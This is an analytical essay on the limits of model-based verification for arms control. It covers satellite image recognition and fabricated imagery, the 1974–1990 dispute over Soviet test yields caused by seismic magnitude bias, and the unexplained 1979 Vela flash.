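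A count of bombers is hard to use without an error rate. Suppose a state has declared 60 bombers and the program misses 5 percent of those on view. One pass over the bases would yield a count of 57 on average, and most passes would yield between 54 and 60. If the state secretly had 63 bombers, the average would be about 60, and an inspector who saw that count would have no reason to object. Averaging many passes would help only if the program missed different aircraft each time, and it could easily keep missing the same ones, such as those parked beside a hangar. The parties could measure the error rate together at declared bases before relying on the program, and use the painted codes to check it afterwards.

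*Sensing the Threat 2026*, a report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, lists two uses of machine learning as proven: detecting changes from a known baseline, and monitoring objects of a known kind over time. It criticizes US intelligence and defence organizations for still relying mostly on human analysts. The think tank is campaigning for faster adoption, and the agencies may have unpublished reasons for caution. Even by the report's account, the programs work best when someone has already established what the images should show.

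Vantor (2026), the American satellite imagery company formerly called Maxar, explains that most detection systems could not find an object they had not been trained on, or one that had changed since training. Vantor sells a newer approach, so it benefits from describing the old one as limited, but its description fits the 2018 tests on nuclear containers, where programs did far worse in surroundings they had not been trained on.

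Nuclear sites are so few that it is hard to measure how often a recognition program would miss one. Glaser (2023) reports in *Deepfake Geospatial Information*, a set of Princeton slides, that his group was training an image generator on 202 satellite images of 185 nuclear power plants. Someone could instead train a recognition program on 148 of those plants and test it on the other 37. Even if it recognized all 37, its true miss rate could be as high as 8 percent, at 95 percent confidence. An accusation always concerns a single country, and a country with three plants would provide almost no data for measuring the miss rate there.

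Missile silos are more numerous, but most of them stand in large fields of near-identical copies, so 100 silos from one field would in effect give a program only one example to learn from. Silos also differ between countries. American silo covers slide open sideways, while Russian ones lift like a hatch. A program trained on one country's silos would therefore face a distribution shift in another's. Ordinary satellite data would not fill the gap, because it also has a strong geographic bias. *There Are No Data Like More Data* (2023), a survey of the data sets used to train such programs, describes this bias and calls for more pictures from poorer countries in particular.

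Synthetic images are one remedy for the shortage of real ones. Glaser's group designed imaginary nuclear plants in a video game engine, varied the time of day, cloud cover and level of activity, and then used an image generator to make the results look like satellite images. They acknowledge in *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* (2024) that the generator learned what nuclear plants look like from the same small stock of real images, so its output varies less than real plants do. A program trained on these images should cope better with clouds and shadows, but it would be no better at recognizing a plant built to look like something else.

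### Hidden and imitated objects

Programs that analyze satellite images have difficulty even with an honest state's sites, and satellite evidence can also fail because of deliberate interference. A state can hide real objects or build decoys, anyone can fabricate an image, and a company or government can withhold genuine images.

China's missile silos are the best-known case of hiding weapons from satellites. Korda (2026) describes in *Eyes in the Sky* how his colleague Hans Kristensen matched a short Chinese state television film of a military exercise to a place on satellite images. The place was a previously unknown missile training area of about 1,000 square kilometres, where China was building new types of silo under inflatable domes like those that cover tennis courts in winter. The domes protected the silos from the desert weather and hid them from satellites.

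In 2021, within about a month, Korda and other researchers used the domes' distinctive shape to find three more silo fields in northern China. The fields had room for 320 silos, more than twice as many as Russia had in operation. US Strategic Command soon confirmed the finds.

People found China's missile silos without a recognition program. An article in The Economist, which Glaser reproduces, describes how the student Decker Eveleth reasoned that China would build on flat land far from American radars in Japan and South Korea. He then searched the empty plains of western China one by one until he found 120 silos in Gansu. A recognition program would have been little use at the start, since nobody had pictures of Chinese silos under domes to train it on. Once Kristensen had found the first ones, a program could have done much of the searching, because white domes are easy to spot in a desert,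 especially when there are more than a hundred in a grid.

The case supports Morić and Korda's claim that large-scale silo construction is now nearly impossible to conceal. It is weaker evidence about smaller projects or successful disguises. The domes did keep satellites from observing the work beneath them, and counting silos does not establish how many missiles there are.

A state can exploit that last difference through imitation. It can leave silos empty to appear stronger or to make an enemy spread its attack, and Morić and Korda expect that some hosts might put decoys in them. They propose that the host paint missiles in distinctive colours, light up the inside of silos and place radar reflectors in the empty ones. These measures make an honest host easier to believe but do not compel a dishonest one to cooperate. Morić and Korda consider a refusal to cooperate or explain a better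 sign of cheating than anything inspectors usually find on site.

### Fabricated images

Until recently, faking a convincing satellite picture took skill. On 30 July 2026, Google added a feature to Google Earth that let users zoom in on any place and type what they wanted to see there. In FAS's *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), Korda used it to put a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one and challenged readers to tell them apart. Within hours, other researchers had made fake images of bomb craters, fires and nuclear power plants.

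Google replied that every such picture carried an invisible watermark, which anyone could check with its apps, and that it blocked harmful topics. According to Korda, researchers quickly disproved the watermark claim, and the craters cast doubt on the claim about harmful topics. Google withdrew the feature on 31 July, saying it would return after work on stronger safeguards. Glaser had pointed out three years earlier that such watermarks identify only pictures made with tools whose makers cooperate, so a forger can use another tool. He would prefer to mark authentic pictures, as the signed cameras in nuclear plants do.

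Fabricated satellite pictures appeared in the war that began when the United States started striking Iran on 28 February 2026. SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?* describes a picture of a ship burning at Iran's Konarak naval base, which the Chinese company MizarVision posted on the first day of the war. Vantor recognized it as its own black-and-white image with colour added by an AI program. The Tehran Times published a much more heavily falsified picture, which appeared to show a destroyed American radar base in Qatar. Fact-checkers traced it to an altered Google Earth picture of a US base in Bahrain.

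Many other fakes circulated. The New York Times found more than 110 AI-generated images and videos about the war in its first two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. Some showed explosions in Tel Aviv that never happened, and others showed protesting soldiers who did not exist.

A government with its own satellites is unlikely to be fooled by a fake image, a point Korda makes about doctored maps. The risk in a treaty dispute is that the wider audience will be misled. A government that wants to accuse a rival can circulate a fake and let others repeat it, and a guilty government can call a genuine image fake. Denial is easier because it doesn't require making an image, and each new forgery makes it more plausible.

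Software can help expose fake satellite pictures, but it would be a poor way to settle whether a disputed picture is genuine. The European Space Agency describes a tool named Verisat that gives an uploaded satellite picture a confidence score and marks the suspicious areas. Geoawesome, a website on mapping technology, warns that detectors often rely on flaws peculiar to one generator and fail when the generator changes, and that cropping or a screenshot can remove the traces they look for. The parties could also dispute a detector's score. An accused state could run a genuine picture through several detectors and publish only the one result that labeled it fake.

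Records of where a picture came from are better evidence. Established companies deliver each picture with the name of the satellite, the time, the exact location and a record of everyone who has handled the file. Because the satellite's orbit is public, anyone can check whether it was above that place at that time. A forger could copy these details, but would also have to match what other satellites recorded.

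### Withheld images

Imagery companies argue that other satellites can help expose fakes. On 29 January 2026, militants attacked an airport in Niamey, the capital of Niger, and news reports carried a picture that supposedly showed the airport with smoke and fire. Vantor's satellite had photographed the real airport the same day. Stephen Wood, who runs the company's news bureau, told SpaceNews that comparing the images showed that the fires were AI-generated and that the picture was of a different airport. He argued that with so many satellites, commercial imagery "makes it easy to point out a fake image".

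This is a good argument where it applies, and Niamey is a fair example. But the comparison worked because there was a genuine picture of the right place from the right day, and Vantor was free to publish it. The second condition did not hold during the Iran war. Planet Labs, which operates the largest fleet of Earth observation satellites, delayed its detailed pictures of all of Iran, allied military bases and the Gulf states, first by four days and then by two weeks. Vantor blocked pictures of American and allied bases.

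A two-week delay in releasing imagery is about as long as the wave of fakes that the New York Times counted, so a picture from the day after a supposed strike would have come out when most people had stopped looking. The fake image of a Qatari radar base was still exposed, because the forger had started from an older published picture of somewhere else. If a forger adds damage to a genuine picture of the right site, only a newer picture can refute it, and the delay holds back newer pictures.

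The companies told the Washington Post that they had not acted on government orders. FAS, however, reports that Planet blocked its Middle East pictures that spring in direct response to a request from the Trump administration. Both accounts can be true, since a request is not an order. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), summarizing the New York Times in December, says the companies comply with such requests from the US government, their main customer.

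In early July, Planet reopened access to about 250,000 pictures taken since 9 March, which documented damage at nearly 800 Iranian military sites, according to Кенер's *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (2026). The oldest had been unavailable for almost four months. By late November the company was again restricting pictures at Washington's request, this time including pictures of Gaza and southern Lebanon that help to assess harm to civilians, according to Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026).

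The stated reason for delaying the pictures is that Iran could use them to aim at American troops. That risk is serious enough to justify some delay, even though the delay also conceals the effects of American strikes and of strikes on American bases. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive matters, because the government that asks for the delay is also the one that knows what the pictures show.

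European pictures are not a complete substitute. Libnanews' *Images satellites* (2026) reports that the European Union has confirmed restrictions on its own satellite images, and that an investigation found a 24-hour lag for Gaza and the West Bank. Kevin O'Connell, whom NEWSru.co.il names as head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said China could easily get around the American limits by supplying pictures of the same areas. In a dispute between Washington and Beijing, the public on each side would then have pictures from companies that answer to one of the parties.

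There are far fewer independent decisions about releasing satellite pictures than there are satellites. When one government can persuade the two best-known companies to withhold pictures of the same region, their fleets count as one source for that region. The companies' reply holds for an airport in Niger, where no powerful government objected to publication. It is weakest for the military sites of the countries that license the satellites or buy most of the pictures.

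Delays in releasing imagery would harm Morić and Korda's proposal less than a refusal to release it. Building a silo field takes many months, so a picture that arrives two weeks late is still useful, and even the four-month gap would have left most of the construction visible. A late picture of a missile being loaded would still be evidence of a violation, though too late to serve as a warning. The two governments would have their own satellites to warn them, but other states and independent analysts could no longer check an accusation while it was shaping opinion.

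The proposal's main protection, a promise not to interfere with national technical means, bars a government from obstructing the other side's satellites but still lets it ask its own companies to withhold pictures of its own bases. Vantor was already blocking pictures of American bases. An agreement that relied on public evidence would need a separate rule requiring companies to keep all pictures of declared sites and release them after a fixed time.

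## The dispute over Soviet test yields, 1974 to 1990

Governments argued over the output of models long before machine learning. From 1976 to 1990 the United States suspected the Soviet Union of testing nuclear weapons above an agreed yield limit, largely because of a formula with two constants that any seismologist could follow. Yields that Moscow published later show fairly clearly who was right.

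### The 150-kiloton limit

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It bans underground weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit was a political choice. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) report in *The Politics of Verification* that the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviet side could answer, his secretary of state raised the offer to 150 because the secretary of defense insisted on it. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of the three limits.

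The limit took effect on 31 March 1976. Neither country ratified the treaty until 1990, but both said they were keeping to it. Bomb designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the two governments agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

Stations around the world easily detected tests of this size, so only the yield was in doubt. Seismologists averaged the P-wave magnitudes from many stations and converted the result into a yield with a formula of the form

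m = a + b log Y

where Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. The constants a and b come from past explosions of known yield. With b at about 0.8, an error of only 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third.

The United States fitted its formula to tests whose yields it knew, which were its own in Nevada and some French ones in the Sahara. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains why the formula failed at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The rock beneath Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, and transmits them strongly. An explosion there therefore has a larger magnitude than one of equal yield in Nevada, a difference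 that seismologists call the magnitude bias. The French data could not reveal the problem because the Sahara site also lies above hot rock.

### A legal Soviet test under the Nevada formula

Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give published constants for both sites:

Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

The Semipalatinsk constants date from 1992, after the dispute had ended. They show what an analyst of the 1970s would have got wrong. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so a Soviet test exactly at the limit has a magnitude of

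m = 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.082

An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get

log Y = (6.082 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.669

which is a yield of about 467 kilotons. A legal test would look like a violation by a factor of three.

Analysts can correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount from the magnitude before using the Nevada formula. The table, calculated from the same constants, shows how much the estimated yield changes with that amount.

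| Correction to the magnitude | Estimate for a 150-kiloton Soviet test | Soviet yield above which a test would look illegal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 467 kilotons | 44 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 264 kilotons | 81 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 173 kilotons | 129 kilotons |
| 0.40 | 150 kilotons | 150 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 130 kilotons | 175 kilotons |

The United States had seen this error in one of its own tests. In 1965 it set off an 80-kiloton device in Alaska, where the rock is also cooler, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

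### The correction of 1977

Soon after the 150-kiloton limit took effect, the US Air Force center that monitors foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields far above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the claims. In 1977 the center's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction, but it recommended only about half of what the seismic data suggested. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the official correction as 0.2 magnitude units, when the evidence already pointed to at least 0.40 for Semipalatinsk.

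Evernden and Marsh write that the government never explained its choice. According to van der Vink and Paine, the panel deliberately chose a cautious value to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. That made some sense, because with the same constants, a correction of 0.6 would have let the Soviet Union test at up to about 280 kilotons without appearing to violate the treaty. However, a correction of 0.2 made any Soviet test above about 81 kilotons look like a violation. A value that cautious is suitable for raising an alarm, but the government used the resulting yields as evidence that the Soviet Union had cheated.

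Officials also emphasized a second kind of error. The government described its seismic estimates as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Robert Barker, the Pentagon official who led the US side in the testing talks, told the Senate in 1987 that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test would have less than one chance in 40 of appearing legal. If the errors were random, two such tests would both appear legal about once in 1,600 attempts, so a cheater could not rely on the errors to hide violations.

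The magnitude bias, by contrast, pushes every estimate the same way, so more stations and more tests don't reduce it, and two hundred tests with the same bias look like a consistent pattern of cheating.

### Who believed the accusation

From the mid-1980s the Reagan administration formally reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Its two main seismic arguments were that the largest Soviet tests had magnitudes well above those of 150-kiloton tests in Nevada, and that the Soviet magnitudes had risen from about 5.8 to 6.2 roughly two years after the limit took effect.

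The high magnitudes could not establish a violation without the right correction. The rise was suspicious only if the early tests had already been at the limit, but by the Semipalatinsk formula a magnitude of 5.8 means about 63 kilotons, well below it. The Office of Technology Assessment also mentions a harmless explanation, that the Soviet Union had moved its larger tests to Semipalatinsk from its Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya.

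Jack Evernden, a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey, had helped demonstrate the bias in the early 1970s. Surface waves were the best check available because they largely bypass the hot rock under Nevada. Evernden and Marsh compared the yields from P waves and surface waves for 33 Soviet explosions. With the Nevada formula and no correction, P waves gave yields three to four times as large as surface waves did. A correction of 0.45 for Semipalatinsk and 0.35 for Novaya Zemlya made the two sets of yields agree. P-wave travel times to a station at Semipalatinsk, which Soviet bulletins had published for decades, also suggested a correction of about 0.45.

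They also made an argument that did not depend on seismic theory. US intelligence had put the yields of several new Soviet missile warheads at 300 to 600 kilotons. The official correction of 0.2 gave yields of 600 to 800 kilotons for the five largest relevant tests before the limit, which matched no known Soviet warhead. A correction of 0.35 gave 400 to 500 kilotons, within the range of the new warheads.

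Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, and Ines Cifuentes reached a similar conclusion. *Nuclear test detection*, an article from the University of Alaska, reports that they put the seven largest Soviet tests of 1976 to 1982 at close to 150 kilotons each, while those who alleged cheating had claimed 260 to 800. Tests of nearly identical size suggest that a government is observing a ceiling, but do not establish its exact level. Evernden and Marsh themselves found that, even with a correction of 0.45, the five largest Semipalatinsk tests averaged about 175 kilotons. They suspected small errors in the magnitudes or the formula, and saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150.

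The government itself was divided. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons and had little to gain from clearing the Soviet Union, found no evidence of cheating, and its director told Congress so in 1985.

Gregory van der Vink and Christopher Paine accuse the Reagan and Bush administrations of using the uncertainty to delay a complete ban on testing. Neither was neutral, since van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had placed its own seismic stations around Semipalatinsk. But even Frank Gaffney, a Pentagon official until shortly before 1988 who opposed a ban, wrote that some in the government welcomed long talks about monitoring methods that would be useless under a complete ban, because the talks put off demands for one. His statement supports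 van der Vink and Paine's account of the negotiating strategy, but it does not show that anyone falsified a yield.

### The Office of Technology Assessment's verdict

The 1988 study found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have estimated yields above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. The same method gave about as many American tests estimated yields above the limit. This would be expected if both countries tested up to the limit and the estimates scattered around the true yields. The study concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with compliance.

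It also reported Sykes's calculations for the six largest Semipalatinsk tests of 1976 to 1986. The yields estimated from P waves alone ranged from 140 to 176 kilotons and averaged 153. Including surface waves where they were available lowered the average to 150. The agreement between the two kinds of wave is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sykes and his colleagues had chosen a correction of 0.35 to make the P waves match the surface waves.

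The study's main recommendation was to calibrate the Soviet site by recording explosions of known yield there. It estimated that combining several kinds of wave would reduce the uncertainty from a factor of 2 to about 1.5 or 1.6, and that calibration would reduce it to 1.3. Administration witnesses told a House subcommittee that the study was flawed. The committee asked for the technical evidence, received none, and said so in a foreword to the printed hearing.

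### The Joint Verification Experiment

The treaty already provided for calibration. Once it was ratified, each side was to give the other the yields of two tests for each geologically distinct testing area. But the Senate would not ratify it, partly because senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields. Without ratification, the United States did not receive the Soviet data that would have improved its measurements.

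There was also a sound objection to relying on declared yields, which was that a government could misstate them. If it declared that a 150-kiloton calibration shot had yielded 100 kilotons, the other side would choose the wrong constant a and underestimate every later test by a third. A 225-kiloton test would then appear to comply with the 150-kiloton limit, so someone other than the host had to measure the calibration shot.

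The Reagan administration favored an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes and shortens the cable, and they estimate the yield from how fast it shortens. The administration claimed an accuracy of a factor of 1.3, no better than the seismic estimate for a calibrated site. According to van der Vink and Paine, an error of one metre in the distance to the bomb shifts the estimate by about 50 kilotons for a test near the limit. The method is also no use against secret tests, because the host has to invite the technicians in.

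CORRTEX could, however, provide an independent yield for a calibration shot. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear test at its own site. The first test, Kearsarge, took place in Nevada in August. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX had put its yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. American officials said the true yield was clearly below the limit, and a measurement 10 percent too high was well within the method's stated error. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that data from distant Soviet seismic stations, the type of evidence Washington had dismissed, gave a yield of 140 kilotons.

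The Soviet test followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification*, calculated its yield from body and surface waves and got 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements. They used calibration curves derived before the experiment, so nobody could have adjusted them to fit the answer. It was only one explosion, but it tested the formula at the site the dispute was about.

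The US government refused to release the yield of the Soviet test, or the yields of five earlier tests that Moscow had also given it, although a critic said in a sworn statement in a later lawsuit that Soviet officials had agreed to publication. Soviet scientists then published the yields of many past Semipalatinsk explosions in a journal. NORSAR (1989) could compare its own magnitudes with published yields, and van der Vink and Paine found that the measurements for four of the explosions agreed with the announced yields to within a factor of 1.3.

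In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the phrase "likely violation" from its yearly report to Congress. It now wrote that past evidence had suggested some tests exceeded the limit, but it did not retract the charge. The two governments signed a new verification protocol in June. It let each side measure the other's tests on site if their planned yield was above 50 kilotons, and record them at seismic stations inside the testing country. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September, and it entered into force on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier, so the United States never used the protocol to measure a Soviet test.

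### A distribution shift in two constants

The Nevada formula failed because of a distribution shift. Its constants came from explosions above hot rock, and analysts applied them to explosions above cold rock. A neural network trained on the same Nevada tests would probably have produced the same error, but with the formula, critics could identify which constant was wrong, by how much, and why.

That did not persuade the government quickly. Officials increased the correction several times over the following decade, so the arguments had some effect, but the evidence for the bias was nearly twenty years old when the government finally softened its accusation. The official constants were also classified, so outsiders had to argue from published ones. Calibration brought the sides together much faster, and the government changed its wording 17 months after the Soviet test of the joint experiment.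 The Cold War was ending in those months, which must have made the accusation easier to drop. Still, a yield that both sides had measured left much less to argue about. The gamma-ray models trained on simulations lack such a measurement.

Later data have supported the critics of the 1980s, who had the bias about right. Howe, Ekström and Richards (2020), in *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses*, fitted a new formula to P-wave magnitudes from a fixed network of stations and found that it very closely matched the yields Russia had announced in the early 1990s. They also found that surface waves, the critics' favorite check, depended on how deep the bomb was buried and gave poor yield estimates, so the check was less reliable than the critics had thought.

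Without calibration, a dispute over yields can last for decades. After India's nuclear tests of May 1998, American seismologists applied the Semipalatinsk formula to the Indian site. Sikka (2009), in *On Yields of May 11, 1998 Indian explosions by network averaged teleseismic*, argued for a formula that suits granite in Nevada and the Sahara, m = 3.93 + 0.89 log Y, and for a yield of about 60 kilotons. Sikka was an Indian weapons physicist, so unlike in the Soviet dispute, the testing side favored the higher yield. A magnitude that gives 60 kilotons in his formula gives about 26 in the Semipalatinsk formula. No foreign team has measured an Indian test on site, so no jointly measured yield exists to show which formula is right.

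## The unexplained flash over the South Atlantic, 1979

In September 1979, a single ageing American satellite recorded what looked like a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. No state admitted to a test, and scientists who have studied the recording still disagree about its cause. This dispute is about whether a nuclear test took place at all, which nobody doubted in the disputes over Soviet and Indian yields.

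### Two flashes and two sensors

The United States used its Vela satellites to check compliance with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere. The satellites looked for the double flash of light that such an explosion produces. Wright and De Geer, in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, explain that a nuclear fireball brightens as it grows, then dims as its outer shock front cools. The cooling front then becomes transparent, and the fireball brightens again as light escapes from its hotter interior. The second flash lasts about 100 times as long as the first. Larger explosions go through these stages more slowly, so the timing also gives an estimate of the yield.

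The satellite, Vela 6911, carried two light sensors (bhangmeters), one more sensitive than the other. Both recorded a double flash at 00:53 Universal Time on 22 September. The light dimmed to a minimum after 5 milliseconds and peaked again after 53, which fits an explosion of one to two kilotons. From 110,000 kilometres up, the satellite could place the source only within an area nearly 5,000 kilometres across, which included parts of the South Atlantic, the Indian Ocean, southern Africa and Antarctica.

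Vela satellites had recorded 41 double flashes before this one, and later data had confirmed that each was a nuclear explosion, according to the National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006), a collection of declassified documents. Vela 6911 itself had recorded twelve of them.

This time the two sensors disagreed. They differed in sensitivity, so their readings were never equal, but the relation between the readings should have stayed the same throughout a flash. If they once read 20 and 10, then whenever the first returned to 20, the second should have returned to 10. The first flash followed this rule and matched past explosions. During the second flash, the more sensitive sensor read too high relative to the other. Two sensors 30 centimetres apart should have the same view of a distant explosion, so the mismatch pointed to something close to the satellite.

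### The Ruina panel's verdict

Three scientists convened by the CIA reviewed the recording first and found it consistent with a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. One of them, the weapons physicist Richard Garwin, wrote on 18 October that he would bet two to one on an explosion. He also suggested that a larger group look for natural causes.

President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, then appointed eight outside scientists, including Garwin, under Jack Ruina, an MIT electrical engineering professor. The panel reported in May 1980 that the signal was "probably not from a nuclear explosion". One member, Wolfgang Panofsky, later called this a "scotch verdict", meaning that the panel considered an explosion not proven (Burr and Cohen, 2016, in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*).

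The panel relied mainly on the mismatch. It also pointed out that the Vela satellites had recorded about a hundred unexplained signals, nicknamed the "zoo". It suggested that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off particles that reflected sunlight into the sensors. A few fast particles would have caused the first flash and a slower cloud of debris the second.

The meteoroid explanation was the weakest part of the panel's case, and the panel did not claim to have proved it. Its strongest argument does not depend on a meteoroid. The satellite was more than two years past its design lifetime and belonged to a fleet known to produce unexplained signals. The recording failed the check that distinguishes a near source from a distant one, and searches for radioactive debris and seismic signals had found nothing convincing. Two other Vela satellites and two early-warning satellites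 with similar light sensors had recorded no flash. The lack of a recording from the early-warning satellites is only weak evidence, since an explosion could have been outside their view or under thick cloud.

### The case that the satellite saw an explosion

Christopher Wright, at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, and Lars-Erik De Geer, a Swedish specialist formerly of the test-ban organization, reanalysed the recording in 2017 using declassified reports. Their best evidence is the first flash, which had the right shape in both sensors. As far as the published reports show, no zoo signal produced a double flash with the right timing and brightness in both. The panel accepted that separate ways of calculating the yield from the recording roughly agreed. An accidental reflection would have had to reproduce all of these features.

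Wright and De Geer also argue that the satellite's shape makes the meteoroid theory unlikely. Only six of its 24 solar panels adjoin the face that held the sensors, and an impact on one of those six would have thrown most of the debris away from the sensors' view.

One possible explanation for the mismatch between the two sensors' readings is the way they handled background light, such as sunlight reflected from the Earth. The electronics normally suppressed this light until a flash triggered a recording. The light then distorted the later part of the curve, usually after about 100 milliseconds. In tests of Vela 6911 after the event, the distortion sometimes began after 10 to 20 milliseconds, and once after only 2 milliseconds. G. H. Mauth of Sandia suggested in 1980 that this effect had raised the more sensitive sensor's reading. The panel heard a version of the idea late in its meetings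 and thought it unlikely.

The panel's report also left out a memory fault that caused the satellite to lose the second half of every recording from July 1972 to March 1978. The one confirmed explosion it detected between March 1978 and May 1980 was too weak to trigger both sensors. Vela 6911 had therefore not recorded a complete double flash with both sensors since June 1972. The panel judged an old instrument by how it had behaved when new, which is an example of distribution shift.

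However, an ageing satellite could also produce false signals. In the later tests, background light rose soon after a millisecond laser pulse, so the same fault might add a second hump to a non-nuclear flash. The hump would have had to peak at the right moment to imitate an explosion, so this explanation is less likely but still possible.

One of Wright and De Geer's calculations overstates their case. From a sample of 83 zoo signals, they estimate that 1.7 percent would be both as faint as the 1979 signal and longer than 100 milliseconds if the two properties were independent. They conclude that such a signal should occur about once in 5,000 zoo events, but 1.7 percent is one in 59, or about one every 16 years of a satellite's operation at the rate in their sample. The error does not affect their argument about the first flash.

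### The search for a second witness

Investigators looked for evidence that didn't depend on the satellite. Its quality varied greatly.

| Evidence | In favour of an explosion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater sound | Navy scientists traced a signal to the Prince Edward Islands, south-east of South Africa | Their report remained secret |
| Upper atmosphere | The Arecibo observatory in Puerto Rico detected a disturbance moving north | Navy scientists saw no connection with the flash |
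| Electrons in space | A weather satellite detected a burst of electrons about two minutes after the flash | The burst was "unusually large but not unique" |
| Air and rain samples | None | Aircraft found no debris, and a New Zealand report of fallout was a false alarm |
| Sheep thyroids | Sheep slaughtered in Melbourne contained iodine-131 | The amounts were tiny |

*Evaluation of Some Geophysical Events on 22 September 1979*, a Los Alamos study by Hones, Baker and Feldman, describes the electron burst. For the Arecibo observation, the Defense Intelligence Agency put the chance of such a coincidence at no more than 2 percent. The significance of that figure depends on how many records the investigators searched. If they had checked 20 unrelated records, each with a 2 percent chance of showing something odd at the right time, the chance of at least one oddity would have been 33 percent. In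 *More from a Ruina-panel Member*, Garwin (2019) recalled a related error, saying that an agency representative's method would have counted any random data as support for an explosion.

The iodine is more specific, because it is a product of nuclear fission with a half-life of about eight days. Iodine from the previous known atmospheric test, in December 1978, would have decayed away long before the sheep died in October and November 1979. The NZ Herald reported that iodine turned up in samples from three slaughter dates, and that the sheep had grazed downwind of the suspected site, where rain fell four days after the flash. De Geer and Wright (2018) conclude in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, a companion to the 2017 paper, that the iodine is consistent with fallout from a small test. Panofsky had dismissed these measurements because he saw an unshielded detector in the laboratory.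 De Geer and Wright reply that this was a different detector, and that the one used for the thyroids was shielded by four inches of lead. That answers his objection, but the measurements still do not show where the iodine came from.

The underwater sound could be decisive. Alan Berman, research director of the Naval Research Laboratory, led about 30 scientists who examined recordings from hydrophones built to track submarines and missile tests. In *The VELA Incident*, Berman (2019) says that every sensor with a clear path to the islands detected a signal and every sensor behind an undersea ridge did not. The differences in arrival time gave the location. If the recordings bear this out, they are very strong evidence, because a satellite fault could not have caused a sound in the ocean.

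Part of Berman's account, written 40 years later, must be wrong. He calls it a smoking gun that the flash came exactly ten minutes before sunrise on the islands' highest peak, the usual time for American and Soviet tests. But in a passage that Garwin quotes, De Geer and Wright put the flash at 3:53 local time, 2 hours and 24 minutes before sunrise. The height of a 700-metre peak could account for only a few minutes of the difference. The mistake concerns the sunrise, not the hydrophones, but it is a good reason to want the original report.

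Even by Berman's account, the report found a preponderance of evidence, not proof beyond doubt. He adds that Ruina's panel gave weight to a CIA sensor system that should have detected a nuclear explosion and did not. Garwin, who had long experience with underwater sound, said in 2019 that he might well accept that the flash was an explosion if he could read the Navy's report, but not on the basis of a narrative.

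### How the answer depends on the prior

The satellites' record of 41 out of 41 does not make it almost certain that the 42nd double flash was an explosion, because most of the earlier flashes came when states were testing openly and often. France and China set off 20 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere between July 1972 and March 1978, but only one more such test is known after September 1979. With fewer real explosions to detect, a larger share of later double flashes would be false alarms.

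The panel asked instead how often the satellites produced strange signals without an explosion. That was a sensible question, but it is only part of the calculation. The odds that the signal came from a test are

odds = (*T* × *q*) / *M*

where *T* is the number of secret tests per year that the satellite would detect, *q* the share of tests that would leave such a mismatch, and *M* the number of false double flashes of this kind per year. The values in the table are invented.

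| Secret tests, *T* | Tests with such a mismatch, *q* | False double flashes, *M* | Probability of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 20 years | 20% | One in 1,000 years | 91% |
| One in 20 years | 20% | One in 25 years | 20% |
| One in 20 years | 80% | One in 25 years | 50% |
| One in 500 years | 20% | One in 1,000 years | 29% |

Someone who considers a secret test very unlikely can reasonably doubt the signal even if malfunctions that imitate explosions are extremely rare. Wright and De Geer's work mainly raises *q*, by offering a reason for the mismatch, and lowers *M*, by making the meteoroid explanation less plausible.

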